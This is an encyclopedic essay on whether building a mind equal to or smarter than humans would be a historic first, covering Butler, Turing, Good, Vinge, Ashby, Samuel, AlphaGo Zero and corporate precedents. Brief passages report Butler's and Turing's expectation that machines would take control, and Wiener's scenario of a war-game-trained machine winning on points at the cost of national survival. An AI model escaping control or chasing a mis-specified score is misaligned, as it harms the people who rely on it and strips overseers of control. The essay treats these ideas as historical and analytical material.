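# Building a Mind Equal to or Smarter Than Our Own: Whether It Would Be a First in History, and How to Tell When AI Reaches or Passes the Human Level

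## The claim and where it came from

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the effort to make computers do what people use their minds to do, such as prove a theorem, translate a letter or plan a journey. Human-level AI would match people across the range of such tasks. Superintelligence would be far better than the best people in nearly all intellectual fields. A decade ago both ideas were far-fetched. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind study by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), reports that human-level AI is now a concrete target for the next ten years at many of the largest AI organisations.

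Many people hold that whoever builds such a system will have done something new in history, and that history will turn on it. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, also from Google DeepMind, write that a system with all human cognitive abilities "would mark a historic moment and a philosophical milestone". This belief contains three claims:

- People can build a mind equal to or better than their own.
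- Nobody has done so before.
- Doing so would change history.

Each of these claims can be true or false independently of the others. Someone might agree that people can build such a mind but deny that it would be new, because parents already raise children cleverer than themselves. Someone else might think it both possible and new, and still expect little from it. Genewein and colleagues mention the view that human-level AI would be a "normal technology", with effects no larger than those of the internet or the smartphone. The claim about history is also conditional, so it could be true even if nobody ever builds such a mind, just as it could be true that a cure for ageing would change history even if nobody ever finds one.

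### From Butler to Vinge

The English writer Samuel Butler made a version of this claim in 1863, four years after Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*, in a letter to The Press, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand. The letter, titled *Darwin Among the Machines*, treated machines as a new kingdom of life, after the mineral, the vegetable and the animal, with human use in place of natural selection. Machines had developed from the lever to the great steamships far faster than any animal had changed. "We are ourselves creating our own successors," Butler wrote, and in the course of ages people would become "the inferior race", kept by machines as people keep horses and dogs. He thought the machines would be kind masters, since they would depend on people to feed, repair and reproduce them, but he ended by calling for every machine to be destroyed. He also wrote of "a fertile union between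 two steam engines", so it is hard to know how much of the letter he meant.

In 1872 Butler reworked the idea in his novel *Erewhon*, whose narrator translates a treatise from an imaginary country. The treatise, *The Book of the Machines*, adds an argument about minds. Anyone looking at the young Earth, a hot ball with a cooling crust, would have thought consciousness could never arise there, yet it did. So another kind of mind might arise too, as different from ours as an animal's is from a plant's. The argument makes the possibility harder to dismiss but gives little reason to expect it. Watches got smaller and better because watchmakers wanted them to, which is no evidence either way about whether a watch could ever think. Butler's account also complicates the idea of a first in history, because in it new forms of life and mind had appeared several times before. Machines differed in how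 fast they developed and in being made by the dominant species they would replace.

Alan Turing, the British mathematician who worked out the theory behind the modern computer, discussed the subject in a 1951 talk, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*. Most of the talk defends the view that engineers could build machines that simulate the human mind very closely, including its mistakes. Turing proposed starting with a fairly simple machine and having a schoolmaster teach it. Near the end, he asked his audience to assume that such machines were a real possibility and to consider what would follow. He said that once machine thinking had started, "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers". The machines would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to each other. He therefore thought people should expect the machines to take control at some stage, and he cited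 the novel *Erewhon*. He gave no date and very little argument for why machines would overtake us so quickly.

I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, defined an ultraintelligent machine in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". A machine that equalled an average adult at everything would fall far short of this, and so would one that beat every physicist at physics but nobody at anything else. Good needed such a demanding definition because he expected the machine to design still better machines, leading to an intelligence explosion.

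Good called this machine the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Gizmodo has pointed out that people often quote the sentence without this condition, which makes a warning read like a promise. History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity* also omits the condition. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build the machine before the end of the twentieth century, but nobody did.

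The American mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge made the boldest version of the claim about history. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) predicted that creating greater-than-human intelligence would cause a change "comparable to the rise of human life on Earth". The comparison rests on the speed of problem-solving. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection allows, while people can imagine "what if" scenarios and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines that ran such simulations at much higher speeds would outpace us by a similar margin. Vinge said he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030, so his forecast is still open.

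In his paper, Vinge wrote that the new intelligence might come from a computer program, from computer networks together with their users, from close links between people and machines, or from biological improvement of the brain. He also distinguished a mind that is faster than ours from one that is better, and doubted that speed alone would be enough. He suggested that a dog's mind, run fast enough to live through a thousand years of a dog's experience, might never arrive at a human insight.

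Vinge called the event the singularity, and for him its essence was superhuman intellect. The word has since come to be used more loosely. In August 2026, Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* described the singularity as the moment when machines begin to accelerate their own evolution, and quoted Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, as saying that we are now in it. AI that helps with AI research could fit Axios' description without being smarter than the researchers.

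### How the term AGI arose and drifted

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is now the usual name for AI with human-like breadth of ability. The earliest known use is in Mark Gubrud's *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), a paper about future arms races. Gubrud meant systems, conscious or not, that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", that can reason with general knowledge, and that could replace a human mind in essentially any industrial or military operation. He thought a machine that merely equaled human intelligence would probably exceed human capability, since it would not tire and its owners could copy it without twenty years of schooling. He also guessed that real systems would develop in unexpected forms and bypass human equivalence.

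Few people noticed the phrase, and others coined it again a few years later. Goertzel writes in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* that around 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin needed a title for a book they were editing on powerful AI with broad abilities. (Burnell and colleagues date the coinage to 2001.) Goertzel told the research institute MIRI that "real AI" would have annoyed people, because narrow AI is real AI too. In philosophy, "strong AI" already meant the thesis that a system that behaves as if it has a mind really has one. Shane Legg, who had once worked for Goertzel and later co-wrote both Google DeepMind papers, suggested "artificial general intelligence". Goertzel had reservations about "general" because every real intelligence is better at some problems than at others.

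The book's description of AGI, which Burnell and colleagues quote, requires some self-understanding and self-control, the ability to solve varied problems in varied contexts, and the ability to learn to solve new ones. It doesn't compare AGI with human beings, so a system could meet it and still be fairly unintelligent.

Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told the science journalist George Musser that many people who say AGI now mean superintelligence, while others mean something about consciousness or a soul. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026), writes that the idea of generality has fused with that of superhuman intelligence. The military journal article *Strong Artificial Intelligence* defines "superintelligence, or artificial general intelligence" as an intellect that greatly exceeds human abilities in every relevant domain. None of these sources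 counted uses of the term, so it is uncertain how far its meaning has shifted. The earlier meaning wasn't strictly limited to human-level intelligence either, since Gubrud's 1997 definition already included the words "rival or surpass". But the same machine could count as AGI under one meaning and not the other, so whether AGI has arrived, as OpenAI suggested it might have in September 2026, depends on which meaning the speaker intends.

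### Language models, agents and benchmarks

Most of the systems in dispute today are language models, which are programs that take in a stretch of text and assign a probability to every possible next word or word fragment. Developers start with random settings, run enormous amounts of text through the program, and after each prediction adjust the settings slightly to raise the probability of the word that actually came next. To produce an answer, the program picks a likely next word, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Good prediction requires facts as well as grammar, since a program cannot reliably continue "The capital of Peru is" without having stored a fact about Peru. Developers then train the model further, for instance by rewarding answers that people prefer or that a computer can check.

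An agent is a language model that can act by using tools, such as a web browser or a program that runs code. Software around the model, called the harness, passes the model's output to these tools and adds the results to the text the model reads. The model then produces the next step, and the cycle repeats until the task is finished.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, such as five hundred algebra problems with one mark for each correct answer. If people take the same test under stated conditions, their results form a human baseline. Turing described a weakness of such tests in 1951, when he said that a sufficiently elaborate machine could do very well on any range of them. He thought this would hardly be adequate proof of thought, because the machine would give itself away by making the same sort of mistake over and over. He would be much more impressed by a machine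 that could learn from experience.

### Level and breadth

How good a system is at a task is separate from its breadth, or how many things it can do. Musser's example is the pocket calculator, which is superhuman at arithmetic but can do nothing else. However much its arithmetic improved, it would be no closer to human-level AI. The first large language models were barely articulate but general, since a user could ask them for almost anything and get some sort of attempt. A language model can become more skilled while its breadth stays much the same.

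In 2023, Google DeepMind researchers turned the distinction into a grid with rows for performance and columns for generality. The version in *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) lists the chess program Stockfish and the protein-structure predictor AlphaFold as superhuman but narrow. It marks superintelligence, a general system that outperforms every human, as not yet achieved. Calculator software is in the bottom row, "No AI", even though it calculates faster than any person, because that row is for programs that aren't AI, however well they perform.

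Breadth comes in degrees as well. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel criticised the original grid for offering only "narrow" and "general", and proposed five levels based on how many tasks a system masters and how varied they are. The criticism seems right, because a system that handles all office work but no laboratory work is clearly neither narrow nor general.

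The strongest public models of December 2026 can do a broad range of tasks, many of them very well. They write fluently on almost any subject, and as agents they carry out long programming jobs. Genewein and colleagues report that leading systems have, often at great expense, translated a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks, found and drafted fixes for nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux operating system, and proved new mathematical theorems. Axios reported in August that in AI research, people still chose the goals, validated the results and oversaw the computing infrastructure.

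### The questions to answer

Judging the claim requires settling several questions in order, because most of the answers depend on earlier ones.

1. Can a maker build something more intelligent than itself at all?
2. If it can, has anything of the kind happened before, and what would count as an earlier case?
3. What is the milestone supposed to mark? A threshold that warns of machines designing their own successors may sit in a different place from one that warns of mass unemployment.
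4. What level of ability, over what breadth of tasks, would make a system human-level or superhuman?
5. Which people should stand for humanity in the comparison: an average adult, an expert in each field, or a whole team?
6. Which tests would show that a system has reached that level, and under what conditions should people and machines take them?
7. If the system is far above people at some tasks and far below them at others, how should a judge get from those results to one verdict?
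8. If money or legal duties hang on the verdict, what wording would let two parties who disagree about AI agree on whether the event has happened?
9. Has any existing system crossed the line?

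## Whether a maker can build something smarter than itself

A crane can lift more than its builders can, and this isn't puzzling. A machine smarter than its designer seems harder to explain, because any judgement it has must apparently have come from the designer. If so, the machine could apply that judgement faster and without getting tired, but could never improve on it.

### Descartes and Lovelace

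In his *Meditations* (1641), the French philosopher René Descartes held that a total cause must contain at least as much reality as its effect, because any surplus would have come from nothing. He used this principle to argue that only God could have caused his idea of God. Applied to machines, it seems to imply that a person of ordinary intelligence can't create a greater intelligence.

The principle doesn't transfer easily to intelligence. Descartes was ranking kinds of thing, with properties below the things that have them and finite things below an infinite one. A person and a machine are both finite things, so this ranking doesn't place one above the other. The objection therefore needs another premise, that a cause can pass on intelligence only if it already has that much. Many qualities don't work that way. A whetstone, for example, can sharpen a knife without being able to cut. Descartes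 was also talking about the total cause, and a designer is only part of the total cause of what a machine does, since the machine may also depend on data, chance and its own experience.

The other classic version comes from Ada Lovelace, who wrote about the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage planned but never completed. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) quotes her 1842 remark that the engine "has no pretensions to originate anything" and can do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". This version is harder to dismiss because it describes how computers work. Every step a computer takes follows from its instructions, so it seems that a programmer who wants good chess moves must first know how to describe them.

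Turing gave several replies to Lovelace, some stronger than others. He agreed with the physicist Douglas Hartree that she had no evidence of machines that could think for themselves, but that lack of evidence did not show such machines were impossible. He added that the Analytical Engine was universal, meaning that with enough storage and speed it could imitate any other digital computer. So if any digital computer could originate something, the engine could have too.

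Turing also reported that machines often surprised him. This is a weak reply, as he half admitted, since the surprises often came from his own careless calculations. But he also identified a real mistake behind the objection, the assumption that anyone who knows a fact immediately knows everything that follows from it. A programmer can know every instruction in a program without knowing what it will do, just as someone can learn the rules of chess in an afternoon and still have no idea how to win.

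Turing's best reply rests on his proposal to teach a simple machine, partly with rewards and punishments. Its teacher would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside". Turing saw learning as a search for behaviour that satisfies the teacher, and he thought it wise to let the machine search partly at random. The teacher has to recognise satisfactory behaviour, which is easier than specifying it in advance. Turing had little evidence that this would work. He had taught one such machine a few things, but he considered his method too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a success. He left open how far a pupil might surpass its teacher.

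### Ashby's chess machine

The English psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby, a pioneer of cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), took up that question. Scientific American's *To Beat a Computer at Chess, Prevent It from Learning* (1950) had already suggested that a chess machine might well defeat the person who designed its program. But a machine could do that just by examining more positions. In *Can a Mechanical Chess-Player Outplay Its Designer?* (1952), Ashby set that advantage aside and asked whether a machine could have a better strategy than any its designer could give it.

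Ashby compared the designer with a father who plays chess badly but wants a champion son. The father can't teach winning strategies, because he doesn't have any. He can still teach the rules and make sure that the son plays many games and learns from the results. Ashby's machine would do the same in four steps:

1. Take a candidate strategy from a random source, which needs no knowledge of chess.
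2. Play games with it.
3. Keep the strategy if it wins and drop it if it loses.
4. Go back to the random source for another candidate.

The designer supplies the rules of chess and the rule for keeping or dropping a strategy, but none of the strategies.

A later editor's introduction to Ashby's work, *Brains, Intelligence, Creativity, and Genius*, connects the argument with a traditional proof of God's existence, which assumes that a machine cannot show more design than its designer put into it. Ashby answered that it can, if the designer lets it use information from its own experience. The machine's true designer is then the person together with the environment. Descartes could accept this, since this combined cause may still contain everything in the effect.

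The American engineers Julian Bigelow and Jerome Wiesner objected that random noise adds no information, so it could hardly be a source of good strategy. They were right about noise, but the information comes from the games, each of which gives some evidence about which strategies work. Identifying one strategy among 1,000 takes about ten bits of that information, or ten yes-or-no answers.

Ashby accepted a restatement of his question as whether the machine can gather statistics faster than its maker. Nothing in logic rules that out, and a machine that plays a million games while its maker plays a hundred does it. But this is a more modest claim, because a maker with unlimited time and patience could presumably have learned the same strategies from the same games. Ashby had excluded speed in choosing moves, but the restated question counts speed in gaining experience.

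### How much selection can add

Suppose that randomly drawn strategies have chess ratings that follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 1,000 and a standard deviation of 200, and that the best strategy the maker can design rates 1,400. About one random draw in 1,450 rates above 1,640, which is 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, so a batch of 1,000 has roughly an even chance of containing one that good. The best of the batch should therefore rate about 1,640. Under the usual rating formula, it would take about 80% of the points in a match against the maker's best design. To find it, the maker only needs to be able to tell who won each game.

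This assumes that the games reliably identify the best strategy. If the correlation between game results and true strength is 0.5, the top scorer will on average be half as far above the mean, at about 1.6 standard deviations. That is a rating of 1,320, lower than that of the maker's own design. If the correlation is zero, the top scorer will on average be no stronger than the mean.

Drawing more candidates helps surprisingly little. The best of a million is about 4.9 standard deviations above the mean, only 1.7 more than the best of a thousand, for a thousand times as much work. Making variations on the best candidate and selecting again usually works better, as happens in natural selection.

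Ashby generalised the idea in *Design for an Intelligence-Amplifier* (1956). He argued that producing answers is easy and that intelligence consists in selecting the right ones. A doodling child might write the equation cos²x + sin²x = 1. By Ashby's calculation, the colliding molecules in a cubic centimetre of air produce it, in a suitable code, over a hundred thousand times a second. The child isn't yet a mathematician because it will just as readily write that the sum is 2. Mathematical training stops the child from writing the false equations, so it writes fewer overall.

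Ashby says selection can also be amplified, much as a stoker who shovels coal into a furnace can turn all the wheels in a factory. In his example, someone hesitates between the only two plumbers he knows and picks one, a choice worth one bit. His secretary then finds that plumber's number among 50,000 in the directory, a choice worth 15.6 bits. The example relies on a directory that somebody had to compile, just as the stoker relies on coal that somebody had to mine. It shows that a maker can draw on a source of selection outside himself, but not that every problem has one.

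Search time is a further obstacle. Ashby estimated that checking every possibility for just the next two moves by each side in a chess position could take nearly a billion billion years, even at a million possibilities a second. He thought most real problems would be easier, because their parts can often be solved separately. If a problem has a thousand parts with a hundred options each, testing every combination at one a second would take a number of years nearly 2,000 digits long, while testing each part separately would take a little over a day. So a test should ideally also show which parts of an answer are good, which the result of a chess game doesn't directly do.

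### Samuel's checkers program

In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959), Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, describes a program he wrote that learned, in 8 or 10 hours of machine time, to play better than he could. He gave it the rules, a sense of direction and an incomplete, partly redundant list of features that might matter in a position. The program had to find out how much each feature counted, and even whether it was good or bad. Samuel deliberately left out standard openings and other expert advice.

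The result doesn't quite meet Ashby's condition. The program normally looked at least three moves ahead, and sometimes as many as twenty, so calculation probably accounts for some of its advantage. Samuel was also no expert at checkers, as Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, noted in *God and Golem, Inc.* The program beat Samuel fairly consistently for a considerable period, but after some further instruction and practice he was able to beat it again.

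Wiener and Samuel drew opposite conclusions from these games. Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, argued that machines "can and do transcend some of the limitations of their designers", and that this could make them dangerous as well as effective. Samuel replied in *Science* that September that a machine is not a genie and that "nothing comes out which has not been put in" (quoted in Today in Science History, *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*). He argued that any intentions a machine seems to have are the programmer's own, or follow from them by rules the programmer specified.

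Samuel defended Lovelace's position even though his own program had beaten him. But he was writing mainly about goals, and his experiment supports him on that point. The program was built to treat having more pieces than the opponent as good. Samuel pointed out that if he reversed the sign of that one term, the program would play "give-away" checkers. Learning would then only make it better at losing its pieces, and it could not discover from experience that this was the wrong game.

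Wiener was writing about skill. He granted that the designer had in one sense built in all the machine's unexpected intelligence, but denied that the designer must have foreseen all its new habits. If Samuel had foreseen them, he should have had no trouble beating the machine. I think both men were right about their own subject, and whether a maker can build something smarter than itself is a question about skill.

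### AlphaGo Zero

Samuel had chosen the features for his program to weigh, but AlphaGo Zero, which the AI company DeepMind built to play the board game Go, used no hand-chosen features. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2017) started with a neural network, a program with many adjustable settings, that had not been trained on Go and played at random. For any position, the network gave a probability for each possible move and an estimate of who would win. A search procedure used these outputs to explore possible continuations and usually found a better move than the network would have chosen alone. The developers then adjusted the network towards the moves the search had chosen and towards the actual result of the game. The improved network made the next search stronger, and the cycle repeated.

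After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol the year before. The developers trained a second network of the same design to predict the moves of human experts. It predicted them better than AlphaGo Zero did but played worse, and AlphaGo Zero overtook it within 24 hours of training.

Much of this strength came from search. A larger version of AlphaGo Zero rated 5,185 with search and 3,055 without it. But an early AlphaGo that had beaten the European champion rated only 3,144 on the same scale, and it used search. AlphaGo Zero without search was therefore nearly as strong, although nobody had taught it anything beyond the rules. This comes close to what Ashby wanted. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) then applied a more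 general version of the method to chess, his original example.

### Learning beyond human text

The objection seems to apply to language models in a new form, because they are first trained to predict what people wrote. Even a perfect predictor of human writing would apparently repeat human mistakes as often as people make them.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, tested this with chess. They trained small models on written records of online games by players below a certain rating, without showing the models a board or giving them the rules. A model trained on players rated up to 1,000 and another trained on players rated up to 1,300 both reached a rating of about 1,500 in matches against a chess program.

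The explanation is a kind of majority vote. Suppose each player finds the right move in some position 60% of the time and otherwise picks another move at random. A model that reproduces this mixture will also be right 60% of the time. Zhang and colleagues prove that, in their idealised setting, such a copy can never beat the best of the players it learned from, because its performance is an average of theirs. But if the model always plays the move to which it assigns the highest probability, it will be right every time, because the players' mistakes are spread over many moves and the right move is the most common one. The models did better than the players they learned from only when the experimenters made them choose in roughly this way.

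This method is limited because a vote can't remove a mistake that most players share. The model trained on players rated up to 1,500 played no better than they did, which the study attributes to a lack of diversity in its data. So a model can surpass every individual it learned from without any outside test, but the chess results give no reason to expect it to surpass them by much.

To go further, developers have returned to testing candidates. They give a model problems whose answers a computer can check, let it try each problem many times, and adjust it to make the successful attempts more likely. This is close to Ashby's procedure, except that the candidates come from a model that has already learned a great deal, so many more of them are worth testing. The Chinese company DeepSeek published an influential example in January 2025. This kind of training, with no worked solutions from people,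 raised one model's score on a hard American mathematics contest for school students from about 16% to over 70%.

Researchers disagree about what such training adds. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue and colleagues, 2025) found that trained models were more often right on the first attempt, but that the original models solved more problems when both had many attempts. This suggests that the training mostly made the models more likely to give good answers they could already produce. Nvidia researchers reported in *ProRL* (2025) that longer training also led to solutions that the original model did not find in any number of attempts.

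The first finding is relevant to where new ideas come from, but it gives little support to Lovelace's objection. A model that gives the right answer once in several hundred attempts, and can't tell which attempt was right, resembles Ashby's doodling child. Learning to give that answer first is a real gain in ability. Some results now also go beyond the human record. Genewein and colleagues list new mathematical theorems among the achievements of leading systems.

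### Where no test exists

A maker needs a reliable way to tell better performance from worse, and enough trials to use it, but doesn't need the skill it wants the machine to have. In Go both are easy to get, because the rules determine who has won and a computer can play millions of games. Mathematics and programming are similar when a computer can check the proof or run the code.

Wiener saw that many human activities are not like this. He compared them with the croquet game in *Alice in Wonderland*, in which the balls are hedgehogs that keep unrolling and the Queen of Hearts keeps changing the rules. Nobody can learn a successful policy for such a game, because nothing counts as success. It is also hard to define an objective test of a wise constitution or a good novel. People can rate the results, but their ratings measure what they like. If the ratings track quality badly enough, a maker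 that selects by them can do worse than if it had used its own judgement, as in the chess example.

Sometimes a test exists but measures the wrong thing. Wiener's example was a machine that learns to direct a nuclear war. It would have to learn from war games, because enough real wars to learn from would probably wipe out humanity. If the games' scoring differs from what the country wants, the machine may win on points at the cost of national survival.

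Ashby was more hopeful about social problems. He imagined asking a machine for a society with fewer than 100,000 unemployed, fewer than ten violent crimes a week and a minimum family income of £500 a year. Anyone could check those figures, but a society could meet all three and still be a tyranny. A single trial might also take years to show results. Ashby proposed running the trials on a model of the society instead, which works only if the model is accurate about the things that matter.

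For now, the argument from selection supports the claim that people can build machines better than themselves at tasks with good tests. Human-level AI would have to match people at the other tasks too. Machines might get there if skills they learn in mathematics and programming carry over to fields like politics or philosophy, but Ashby's argument doesn't guarantee that they will. Whether the skills carry over is also hardest to check in these fields, because they lack good tests.

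## Whether it would be the first time

Parents have always produced minds as good as their own, and sometimes better ones. People have also founded companies that do things no single person could do, and built calculators that beat everyone at arithmetic. So whether human-level AI would be a first depends on what exactly would be new about it. Four conditions make the claim precise:

1. Purpose: people set out to make it.
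2. Separateness: it is an agent in its own right, and not just some of its makers working together.
3. Breadth: it matches or passes its makers across a broad range of intellectual tasks.
4. Extendibility: its makers can repeat the method, and improve it to get something more intelligent still.

Purpose doesn't require the makers to design every detail. AlphaGo Zero's developers never chose its moves, but they meant to build a strong Go player. For separateness, *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (2026) sets out a useful definition of an agent from the philosopher Christian List. An agent has states that represent how things are, states that represent how it would like them to be, and the ability to act on its surroundings accordingly. The idea of extendibility comes from the philosopher David Chalmers, who in *The Singularity* (2010) calls a method of making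 intelligence extendible if people can easily improve it to get more intelligent systems.

No familiar precedent clearly meets all four conditions, though some come close.

| Candidate | Purpose | Separateness | Breadth | Extendibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children and pupils | Often | Yes | Yes | Very little |
| Human evolution | No | Yes | Yes, compared with our ancestors | Nobody controls it |
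| Bred animals | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, but slowly |
| Embryo selection | Yes | Yes | Yes | Perhaps, but slowly |
| Calculators and chess engines | Yes | Engines perhaps | No | Yes |
| Companies and states | Yes | Disputed | Disputed | Partly |
| Markets and the scientific community | Partly | No | Disputed | Partly |

### Children and pupils

Leopold Mozart, a composer who wrote a respected textbook on violin playing, set out to make his son Wolfgang a great musician, and Wolfgang soon outdid him. Some children surpass their parents at almost everything, and a child is clearly a separate agent. Such children therefore meet the first three conditions, at least when their parents or teachers were aiming for that kind of result.

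Chalmers argues that human-level AI would soon lead to AI more intelligent than any person if people could extend the method that produced it. He points out that not every method can be extended. Reproduction is the standard way of making human-level intelligence, but he notes that getting better at it wouldn't produce geniuses. Leopold Mozart had no way to produce another child as gifted as Wolfgang or more so. Chalmers allows that genetic engineering might one day make reproduction extendible. People can already improve almost any program, so if a learning algorithm produced human-level AI, its developers could probably soon improve the algorithm or let it learn for longer.

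This reply leaves out upbringing, which people have improved. Average scores on intelligence tests rose by about three points a decade in many countries during the twentieth century, and better schooling and nutrition probably explain much of the rise. But psychologists disagree about how much of it was a real gain in intelligence, and scores have since stalled or fallen in several rich countries. So people can extend the method a little, but nobody knows how to keep extending it.

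There is a good reason to require extendibility beyond keeping children out, since a single clever machine that nobody could copy or improve would matter about as much as a single clever child. But the condition has an odd consequence for brain emulation, which means simulating a brain in enough detail to reproduce its behaviour. Chalmers notes that, beyond a certain point, emulating brains more accurately wouldn't make them more intelligent. The first emulated person would therefore fail the condition, at least without some further method of increasing intelligence, even though it would surely be a first.

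Building a mind at least as smart as our own may be a first because its makers could copy it. Genewein and colleagues point out that people can copy a digital system's memories along with its program, so each copy would start with everything the original had learned, whereas every child has to be raised separately. Being able to repeat the method this easily may be enough to make it a first, even if nobody can improve the method.

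### Evolution, breeding and narrow machines

Evolution has already turned less intelligent animals into more intelligent ones, including us. Chalmers uses this as evidence that human-level AI is possible, since evolution produced human intelligence without foresight and people can plan. He also allows that evolution might count as an indirect case of less intelligent systems creating more intelligent ones, though he reserves the word "creation" for something more direct. A smarter-than-human AI would therefore not be the first case of greater intelligence coming from lesser, but none of our ancestors was trying to produce us.

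Animal breeders do have a purpose. Starting in the 1920s, the American psychologist Robert Tryon bred one line of rats from those that made few mistakes in a maze and another from those that made many. After several generations, the two lines' error counts hardly overlapped. But when later researchers tested both lines on other tasks, the "bright" rats were often no better than the "dull" ones. Breeding can improve an animal's performance on a particular test, but no breeder has produced an animal that comes close to people across the range of mental tasks.

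Selecting human embryos is a more serious candidate, because it starts from the human level. A few companies already sell genetic tests that they say predict intelligence. Suppose a couple's embryos would differ in adult IQ with a standard deviation of 10 points, and the test's predictions correlate at 0.3 with the outcome. The best-scoring embryo of ten would then be about five points above the batch average. If every generation did this and the gains kept adding up, a rise of fifty points would take about 250 years. Biologists might shorten this a great deal if they learned to grow eggs and sperm from embryo cells, since they could then run several rounds of selection without waiting for anyone to grow up. In that case, people might meet all four conditions through biology before they did so through AI.

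Calculators and chess engines are simpler cases. People built them on purpose and keep improving them, and a chess engine might even count as a very limited agent under List's definition. But their abilities are far narrower than a human mind's.

### Whether companies already qualify

Danzig (2022) argues in *Machines, Bureaucracies, and Markets as Artificial Intelligences* that people have been building artificial intelligences for centuries. Markets, bureaucracies and computers reduce the world to narrow inputs, such as prices or the entries on a form, and find patterns in them in quantities and at speeds that no person could manage. Danzig concludes that machine intelligence is less unusual than it looks when people compare it only with a human mind.

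Kuipers (2012), in *An Existing, Ecologically-Successful Genus of Collectively Intelligent Artificial Creatures*, argues that large companies are agents because they have goals, plan how to reach them and act on the plans. He also argues that they are distinct from even their most powerful members. In 1985 Apple pushed out its founder, Steve Jobs, which couldn't have happened if Apple and Jobs were the same agent. Kuipers answers the objection that some of Apple's managers simply defeated another by arguing that such struggles are how a company makes decisions, much as competing signals between neurons are how a brain makes them.

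Lobbying may be the best example of companies outdoing individuals. Hillis (2019), in *Emergences*, says that companies can follow the details of bills going through Congress in ways that no individual can, and that this gives them more influence over government. He also thinks that companies develop goals that don't quite match those of their founders, shareholders, employees or customers. Technology strengthens this tendency. Employees could once ignore a silly or unkind company rule, but they often can't when the rule is built into the software.

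The philosopher Nick Bostrom rejects the comparison. Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, says that companies and the scientific community don't meet his definition of a superintelligence, because they aren't intellects and because in many fields they do much worse than one person. Nobody can have a real-time conversation with "the scientific community", for instance. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 5* summarises, he distinguishes three forms:

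- A speed superintelligence does what a person can do, but much faster.
- A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds working together. It is best at work that they can split into parts and do at the same time.
- A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people can't do in practice, as people can do things that other animals can't.

Companies come closest to collective superintelligence, although Bostrom reserves that term for systems far more powerful than any existing group. AISafety.info gives examples of what groups can and can't do. A company can design every part of a smartphone, which is far beyond any one person, but no number of employees could write an operating system in one minute. Ten thousand average physicists working together would probably not have come up with general relativity, which Einstein did.

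The Einstein example is a thought experiment, but chess provides a real case. In 1999 Garry Kasparov, then the world's top player, played a game over the internet against tens of thousands of people, who voted on each move. They had a day for each move and advice from several strong young players. Together they played far better than most of them could have alone, but Kasparov won after four months. As with the chess models of Zhang and colleagues, voting could remove scattered mistakes, but it couldn't supply an idea that few of the voters would recognise as good.

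Groups are also slow. *Superintelligence 5* observes that if someone steals chewing gum from the American retailer Target, an employee can react at once, but no faster than any other person. Any extra intelligence the company brings to the problem went into its procedures months or years earlier.

*Intelligence explosion in organizations, or why I'm not worried about the singularity* defends the comparison. Luke Muehlhauser of MIRI had told its author that no organisation is as versatile as a person, because the same organisation is rarely best at, say, composing music, proving theorems and playing the stock market. The essay replies that we should judge an organisation only by the skills its goals require. But by that standard a chess engine would be fully intelligent, because it needs no skill except chess.

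Muehlhauser's other point is that the brains of an organisation's members must fit inside skulls. The essay has a better reply to this one, which is that organisations also use computers, which don't have to fit inside skulls, and can buy more of them. This matters more now than when the essay appeared. But if the computers do the thinking, the organisation is an example of AI, so it can't be a precedent for AI.

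Separateness is the hardest criterion for companies to meet. Kuipers himself says that most of a company's knowledge is in the minds and skills of its members. A company may be separate from Steve Jobs, but it isn't separate from people, and if everyone left, nobody would be there to think. Companies show that when people can divide the work, they can organise themselves to do better than any one of them could, which is an important achievement but doesn't create another mind. States are similar. Markets are even weaker candidates because they have no goals of their own. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* argues that neither markets nor bureaucracies have anything that could reasonably be called intentionality.

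Whether companies count as minds makes little difference for superintelligence if the standard is high enough. Genewein and colleagues require a system that reliably outperforms hypothetical groups of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts, each group working on one problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. A machine that could do this in virtually every field would be new either way. The dispute does matter for human-level AI, because someone who thinks Apple is already an artificial agent more capable than any person has little reason to regard a human-level machine as a first.

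### Other human species

Neanderthals don't belong in the table, because nobody made them. They are relevant to a different claim, that human minds have always been the only ones of this kind. In February 2026 Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues wrote in *Nature* that AI now has general intelligence, and that humans had never shared it before. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes the passage.

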